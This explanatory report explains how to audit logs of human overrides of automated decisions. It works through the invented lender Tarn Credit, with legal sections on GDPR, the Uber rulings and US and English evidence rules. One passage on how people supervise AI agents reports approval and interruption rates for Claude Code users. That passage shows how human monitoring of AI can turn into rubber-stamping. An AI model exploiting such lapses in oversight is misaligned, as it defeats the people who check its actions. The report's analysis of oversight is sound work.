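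Later research supports the finding in part. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions made with the same kind of tool. The score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The reduction is evidence that the workers influenced the outcomes, though it does not prove that each decision was better.

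*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments in other settings. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an override improved a decision, or that reviewers who made the hotline decisions well would do equally well with loans.

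### Whether the stated reasons are true

A reason is useful because an auditor can compare it with the file. The most informative study of this, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), is also about drug alerts, specifically drug-interaction alerts in American primary care. The researchers took the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, chose eight overrides at random from each, and compared all 496 with the patients' charts.

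About 68% of the overrides were appropriate. In 121 of these, the prescriber's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. The charts showed that they did so in only 43 of the 121 (36%). In 78 of the 496 overrides, the prescriber reported that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the chart contained no evidence of this.

The researchers picked the most frequent overriders, so these prescribers were not typical. Some may also have monitored patients without writing it down. Even so, an auditor who accepted "will monitor" as evidence of monitoring would have been wrong in most of these cases. A promise to do something later is a particularly weak reason for an override unless someone checks whether it happened.

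The override was appropriate in all 121 cases, including the 78 where no monitoring followed, so a good decision can come with a false reason. A bad decision can also come with a true one. When the second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to pay for van Terheyden's test, the reason given in the letter was that his records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency. That may well have been true, but the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An auditor who checked the reason only against the records would have accepted it.

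For each sampled override at Tarn Credit, the auditor can therefore check whether the stated fact is true and whether it supports the decision. In case 4471, the auditor would check whether the payslip shows the second salary and whether that salary makes the applicant eligible under the lending rules. The log shows that R-14 opened the payslip three minutes before deciding, which makes it more likely that the salary was the real reason.

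Patterns across many reasons can also suggest carelessness. If "income evidence" is both the first item on the menu and the most common code, reviewers may be choosing it because it is at the top. To test this, Tarn Credit could show half of its reviewers the codes in a different order. If the most common code changes with the order, the auditor should not rely on the codes. Identical sentences are weaker evidence of carelessness, because cases can be alike. But a repeated sentence about "the February payslip" is hard to defend in a file that has no February payslip.

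### How people supervise AI agents

The same difficulties appear when people supervise AI agents, which ask for permission far more often than a lending system does. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. That rate is close to the 95% of recommendations that Tarn Credit's reviewers accept, and it is just as ambiguous, because most of the requests may have been harmless or users may have stopped reading them.

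Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

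Experienced users had probably moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. An auditor would therefore conclude that they supervise less if he looked only at approvals, and more if he looked only at interruptions. The study can't establish that the change made them better supervisors, because the figures do not include how many errors each group missed. People who trust the agent may also be more likely to keep using it long enough to become experienced. If Tarn Credit's staff supervised an agent, the auditor would need the approvals, the interruptions and a sample of the agent's errors.

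### When human involvement counts in law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's introductory recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that other law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

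The word "solely" makes the quality of review a legal question. Tarn Credit's refusals fall outside Article 22(1) if R-14 really reviews them, but may fall within it if R-14 only clicks. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

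The Amsterdam District Court considered this question in March 2021, when it decided two cases between Uber and its drivers and one about Ola, a similar company. It required Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). In the case about Uber deactivating drivers' accounts, however, the court accepted that Uber's staff had investigated the drivers first.

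A month later, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate other drivers because the decisions to dismiss them had been solely automated. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber also had to pay €3,536.89 in costs. Uber offered no defence, so the court gave a default judgment without testing any evidence of human review.

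The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that evidence in the original deactivation case and ruled on 4 April 2023. Uber had notified the drivers that it was closing their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that Uber had no personal contact with them, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that Uber treated the decisions as final. Uber relied on its employees' reviews, but the court was not persuaded, partly because Uber had not explained what qualified those employees to judge the cases. According to Eurofound, an EU research agency, the court found that the reviews were only a symbolic act.

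The second Uber ruling that day covered a wider set of decisions. The drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings, according to another WageIndicator summary. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions too. It also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold the information drivers needed to understand those decisions.

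Uber had a review process staffed by employees, but could not show that they had meaningfully reviewed these drivers' cases. Tarn Credit's expanded entry for case 4471 would help show meaningful review because it records R-14's authority and the payslip that R-14 opened. Tarn Credit would still need training records to show that R-14 was competent.

The 684 short reviews are more open to challenge. Article 22 protects each person individually, so if a reviewer spent four seconds on a refusal and opened no documents, the applicant could argue that the review was symbolic in their case. Tarn Credit could not rebut this with its 5% override rate, because that rate comes from other people's applications.

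A later ruling could make the acceptance rate relevant. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding. If Tarn Credit's vendor calculated and supplied the scores, a log with 95% acceptances might help an applicant show that the lender relied on them heavily. It would not be conclusive, because a reviewer who checked every file independently would also agree with accurate scores most of the time.

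Regulators can impose penalties much larger than the costs in the 2021 case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions of drivers' accounts in the Netherlands between 2020 and 2022, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026). The summary lists insufficient human oversight and failure to inform the drivers as the grounds, but does not break down the fine between them.

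## Carrying out the audit and wording its conclusion

The tests for tampering, missing entries, faulty clocks and careless reviews work best in a fixed order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Average review times mean little, for example, if someone has removed the shortest reviews from the log. An auditor of Tarn Credit, the invented lender, would first decide which claim to test and get the log from its source. They would then verify the log's integrity, establish how complete it is and check its timestamps. Finally, they would select cases, check them against other evidence and draw a conclusion.

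An audit can sometimes continue after a step fails. If the auditor can work out which entries or claims the failure affects, the auditor limits the conclusion to the others. If any of them could be affected, the audit cannot support any claim that depends on that step. Similarly, auditors of company accounts qualify their opinion when a problem is serious but confined, and decline to give one when they lack evidence on matters that could affect the accounts as a whole.

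### Fixing the claim and getting the log

Suppose Tarn Credit's policy reads: "All automated recommendations are subject to human review, and every override is logged." An auditor can't test this as it stands. In March 2026, 8,800 of the 10,000 applications went out without review unless someone stopped them, and "override" might or might not include reversals. The commentary on Mondaq suggests checking eight elements of a control: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Asking what triggers a review, who does it and what they see would turn the policy into claims precise enough to be false:

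- If a person changed the outcome of an application received in March, the log has an entry for the change.
- Before accepting a recommended refusal, the reviewer opened the applicant's documents.

The auditor should also agree on a tolerance with whoever will rely on the report, such as a 5% exception rate for each claim, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise Tarn Credit could argue afterwards that any exceptions the audit found were minor. If the company insists on an untestable phrase, such as "robust human oversight", the auditor should leave it out of the opinion.

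Tarn Credit will probably offer a spreadsheet of overrides. The auditor should instead get read-only access to the log database, or sit with the engineer who runs the query and keep the query's text, the number of rows and a fingerprint of the resulting file. A filter for "final" decisions, for instance, might drop every override that a supervisor later reversed. If Tarn Credit is on Central European Time, a query for March in UTC would miss the first hour of 1 March and include the first two hours of 1 April.

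If Tarn Credit or its vendor refuses access, the auditor can still compare the spreadsheet with payments and letters, and report on the entries that match. But someone may have removed entries before the export, so without access the auditor cannot conclude that the log is complete.

### Integrity, completeness and times

To verify the log's integrity, the auditor recomputes the hash chain and compares it with the external anchors. If the anchors matched only up to midnight on 16 March, the auditor could rely on the entries up to then. For later entries, they could look for an old backup or use only those that an outside record confirms. If Tarn Credit had never lodged an anchor, the auditor could describe a log with a valid chain as "internally consistent" but not as "unaltered".

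Proof that someone deliberately removed entries would be more serious. The same person might have been able to change loan decisions too, so the auditor would have to reconsider every record that person could have altered. In the rest of this example, all the anchors match.

Reconciliation found entries for 57 of the 69 changed outcomes in March. The other 12 are 17% of the total, which exceeds the 5% tolerance, so the first claim has failed. The auditor continues because the 57 entries are still usable and the second claim is still open. If the software had overwritten the system's original outputs, the auditor would have had nothing to compare with the final decisions and could not have measured completeness.

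Clock faults mostly affect claims about time. If nobody at Tarn Credit knows how accurate its clocks were in March, the auditor has to drop any claim about review times or about whether an override came just before or just after a letter, but can still report the number of overrides.

Clock errors are easier to allow for when their maximum size is known. Suppose they could add up to 3 seconds, and opening and reading a payslip takes at least 12 seconds. The auditor can then say that a reviewer had no time to read one only if the recorded review time is under 9 seconds.

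### Selecting and corroborating cases

The auditor, not the company, should choose the cases, because results from cases the company picked would apply only to those cases. At Tarn Credit, the auditor takes the 12 changed outcomes with no log entry, all 57 overrides, and the random sample of 200 acceptances that second reviewers also decide blind. The auditor counts a case with a missing file as an exception, because replacing it with another case would hide the kind of problem the auditor is looking for.

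Screens, messages and interviews can supply some of what the entries leave out about how reviewers worked.

The auditor can open case 4471 in a copy of the software version that Tarn Credit used in March, to see whether the payslips were easy to find and whether "approve" worked for an account with R-14's permissions. Managers' emails from the end of the quarter may show that they asked for faster reviews or more approvals. Call recordings may explain changes missing from the log.

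R-14 is unlikely to remember one loan among hundreds, so an interviewer will learn more by asking how R-14 usually works. The interview should be held before R-14 sees the log and without a manager in the room. If R-14 describes opening the payslips every time but the log lists no opened documents for many cases, the auditor needs to resolve the contradiction.

Suppose the log lists no opened document for 81 of the 200 sampled acceptances. (The figures in this paragraph and the next are new and invented.) Reviewers say they sometimes read payslips in the company's document archive instead of the loan software, and the archive's access records confirm this for 9 of the 81. That leaves 72 cases, or 36% of the sample, with no sign that the reviewer opened anything. The 95% confidence interval for all 1,083 acceptances is roughly 30% to 43%, so the second claim has failed too.

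The auditor also finds explanations for 10 of the 12 missing entries. Call recordings show that a supervisor decided seven of the cases by phone. Three more are the cases that never went to a reviewer, which the auditor traces to an administrator's account using the database's transaction log. The auditor reports the remaining two entries as unexplained.

### The proof drill

An audit like this can take weeks. In March 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposed a much smaller test in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review. In a proof drill, a team from several departments has a set time to reconstruct one recent AI-influenced case from records. The time limit depends on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations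 hold exercises because a written plan may not work in an emergency.

The team produces a short file that an outsider can follow from start to finish. It needs four things:

1. A timestamped trail of the input, the system's output, any human edits and the action taken.
2. A record of the system in force at the time, including its version, instructions, main settings and the approval of any important changes.
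3. The main inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from.
4. The person responsible for review and escalation, the checks that took place, monitoring results for the period, and the reasons for any important changes made afterwards.

For case 4471, the expanded log entry would contain the output, the decision, the times, the system version and a reference to the payslip. The team would still have to find out who approved the settings of 17 February, how the payslip reached Tarn Credit, and whether anyone told the vendor that the score had left out a second salary. Different departments probably hold the records needed to answer these questions. An auditor who tested only the log might never discover that nobody could combine those records.

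Bouzoukas wants regulators to use the drill in routine examinations and after complaints. If the organisation can't produce the file in time, the regulator should treat the failure as a gap in its controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. Someone should then take responsibility for fixing the gap, and the organisation should repeat the drill.

A failed drill is more informative than a successful one, because it proves that the organisation could not reconstruct at least one case in time, while a success is weak evidence about the other cases. Of the 1,200 cases that Tarn Credit sent to reviewers in March, 1,140 (95%) have a review record. If that share stayed the same all year and each monthly drill used one case chosen at random, all twelve drills would find a review record with probability 0.95¹², or 54%.

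The drill would be more sensitive if it drew only from changed outcomes. A changed outcome has a log entry 83% of the time, so twelve of them would all have entries only about 10% of the time. But to find the changed outcomes, Tarn Credit would have to compare outputs with final decisions, which is most of the work of testing the whole month.

Whoever requests the drill should choose the case, since a company would prefer one with a tidy file. The company could also write a missing record within the seventy-two hours, so the regulator should check that the records have recording times, and preferably external anchors, from before the request.

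Bouzoukas argues that a supervisor can learn something real without auditing the entire system. That seems right if the supervisor wants to know whether a company can find and connect its records. To learn how often records are missing, the supervisor needs to test a whole period, and a failed drill would be a good reason to order such a test.

### Admission and weight in American courts

A judge first decides whether to admit an override log, which means letting whoever decides the facts consider it. The judge or jury then decides the log's weight, meaning how much it proves. A court may admit a log and still find it unconvincing.

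In US federal courts, the judge generally must find it more likely than not that evidence meets the conditions for admission. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, recommended publishing a proposal to add this standard to the text of Rule 104(a). The standard's absence from the text had caused confusion, and many courts had treated the conditions for admitting expert testimony as questions of weight rather than admissibility.

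The first obstacle to admitting a log is the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. R-14's note that the February payslip shows a second salary is such a statement. Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, allows it under three conditions. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The company must have kept the record in the regular course of business, and making such records must have been its regular practice.

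A records custodian or another qualified witness has to establish these points, in person or in a written certificate. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source, or the way the company prepared it, makes it untrustworthy. An entry that the software writes two seconds after the decision fits the exception well, but an explanation that a supervisor types in September, after a complaint about a decision in March, does not.

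The time of 10:15:45 raises a different question because it was supplied by the software, not stated by a person. The party offering it must authenticate it by showing that the record is what they claim it is. Under Rule 902(13), they can do this without calling a witness by providing a qualified person's certificate that the electronic system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for data copied from a device or file, confirming that the copy matches the original, usually because the two have the same fingerprint. Both rules require the party to give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

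A certificate under Rule 902(14) would prove that the court has an exact copy of Tarn Credit's log file, even if an administrator had deleted ten overrides before anyone copied it. Rule 901(b)(9), an older way to authenticate a system's output, calls for evidence that the system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. It also reports a warning from inside the rule-making process that repealing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine-generated evidence.

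Under Rule 803(7), a party can also use the absence of an entry from a regularly kept record to prove that something did not happen, unless the other side shows that the record is untrustworthy. If Tarn Credit cited the lack of an override entry to argue that nobody had overridden a decision, the applicant could reply that 12 changed outcomes from the same month also lack one. The judge might exclude the evidence for that reason, or admit it and let the jury decide how much it proves.

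### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 concerns AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wanted to stop parties from avoiding these requirements by presenting the output through someone who had run the program but did not know how it worked.

The committee's first draft was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Responses were mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and others wrote that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on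 expert testimony already cover complex computer analysis.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule yet and rewrote it for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, a term most commentators had found too broad. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. As of August, the committee was planning a small autumn conference on the draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

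Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would probably not apply to most of an override log. A record that R-14 approved a loan at a certain time is not a prediction or an expert opinion. The rule might apply to the applicant's score of 587 if a party used the score to prove that the applicant was likely to default, but it should not apply if the party used the score only to show what the system had recommended.

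### The English presumption about computers

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer-produced document in a criminal case to prove that the computer was operating properly and that nobody had used it improperly. Parliament repealed that section.

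*The Data Bill*, a Computer Weekly opinion article that criticises the presumption, says it applies in civil cases too. It argues that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is usually available only to people with access to the system. If an English borrower claimed that a lender had backdated an override, the lender would have the clock records and the database's transaction log, and the borrower might not know that either existed.

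The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Under her amendment, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who seemed determined, according to Lord Arbuthnot, to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

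The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft amendments on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the draft is meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. It is therefore much narrower than Chakrabarti's amendment.

One of these, section 129, applies when computer output depends on information a person supplied. The party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. Tarn Credit's score of 587 depended partly on the income the applicant entered, so in an English criminal case, a prosecutor who used the score as evidence of the applicant's finances would first have to prove that the income figure was accurate.

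Committee members also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Lord Arbuthnot had already answered a similar objection in the March debate. Citing a letter from the minister, he said that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and their criminal processes have not ground to a halt.

The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and left the hearsay rules unchanged, so the presumption remains. Arbuthnot had also asked whether the government would deal with civil cases, which the criminal rules do not cover.

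A dispute over a loan would normally be a civil case. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English civil courts can admit hearsay, and an officer of a company can certify its business records. The Act lists circumstances that affect the weight of hearsay, including whether the person made the statement at the time of the event and whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent the facts. The timing of R-14's entry would count in its favour, but the entry would carry less weight if emails showed that a manager had been pressing reviewers to approve more loans. In the Horizon prosecutions, too, the damage came from the weight courts gave the computer records after admitting them.

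### Tarn Credit's final opinion

The auditor has to word each conclusion to claim no more than the evidence supports. The table lists what Tarn Credit would like to say about March 2026, what the auditor found, and what the auditor can write in the report.

| Tarn Credit's claim | Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the log | Valid hash chain; nightly anchors match | "The entries have not changed since the midnight after each was written. We cannot exclude earlier changes." |
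| The recorded overrides are genuine | 57 entries compared with letters and payments | "All 57 recorded overrides match changed outcomes." |
| All overrides were logged | 69 changed outcomes, 57 with an entry | "12 changed outcomes have no entry. There may be other unlogged interventions that did not change the outcome." |
| Reviewers override 5% of recommendations | 1,140 review records; 60 cases without one | "Reviewers overrode the system in 57 of 1,140 recorded reviews. A further 60 cases sent for review have no review record." |
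| Reviewers considered each case | Opened documents, archive records and interviews for 200 random acceptances | "In 72 of 200 cases, we found no sign that the reviewer had opened the applicant's documents." |
| Reviewers catch the system's mistakes | Blind second review of 57 overrides and 200 acceptances | "Second reviewers agreed with 40 of the 57 overrides and judged 6 of the 200 accepted refusals to be wrong." |

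An overstated opinion might read:

> Tarn Credit keeps a complete, tamper-proof record of human oversight. In March 2026, its reviewers considered every case referred to them and overrode the system where appropriate.

"Complete" is wrong because 12 entries are missing. "Tamper-proof" is also wrong because the log is only tamper-evident. The auditor can't know that reviewers considered every case, and has evidence that in many cases they did not open the documents. "Where appropriate" doesn't account for the 17 overrides that the second reviewers disagreed with.

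The evidence supports this opinion instead:

> We examined Tarn Credit's override log for applications received from 1 to 31 March 2026, which we obtained directly from the log database. All 57 recorded overrides match changed outcomes. A further 12 changed outcomes, 17% of the total, have no log entry, which exceeds the agreed limit of 5%. We could not determine how many other interventions went unrecorded. Tarn Credit's rules require reviewers to open the applicant's documents, but we found no sign that they had done so in 72 of 200 randomly selected acceptances. In our opinion, Tarn Credit's controls over logging overrides and checking documents did not operate effectively in March 2026.

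This opinion is much less favorable, but the auditor doesn't accuse anyone of hiding overrides because there is no evidence of intent. The opinion also doesn't imply that the 72 applicants should have received loans, since a reviewer can correctly refuse a loan without opening a payslip.

The opinion applies only to March. If Tarn Credit gave supervisors a way to log decisions they make by phone, the auditor would have to test later cases before saying that the change had worked.
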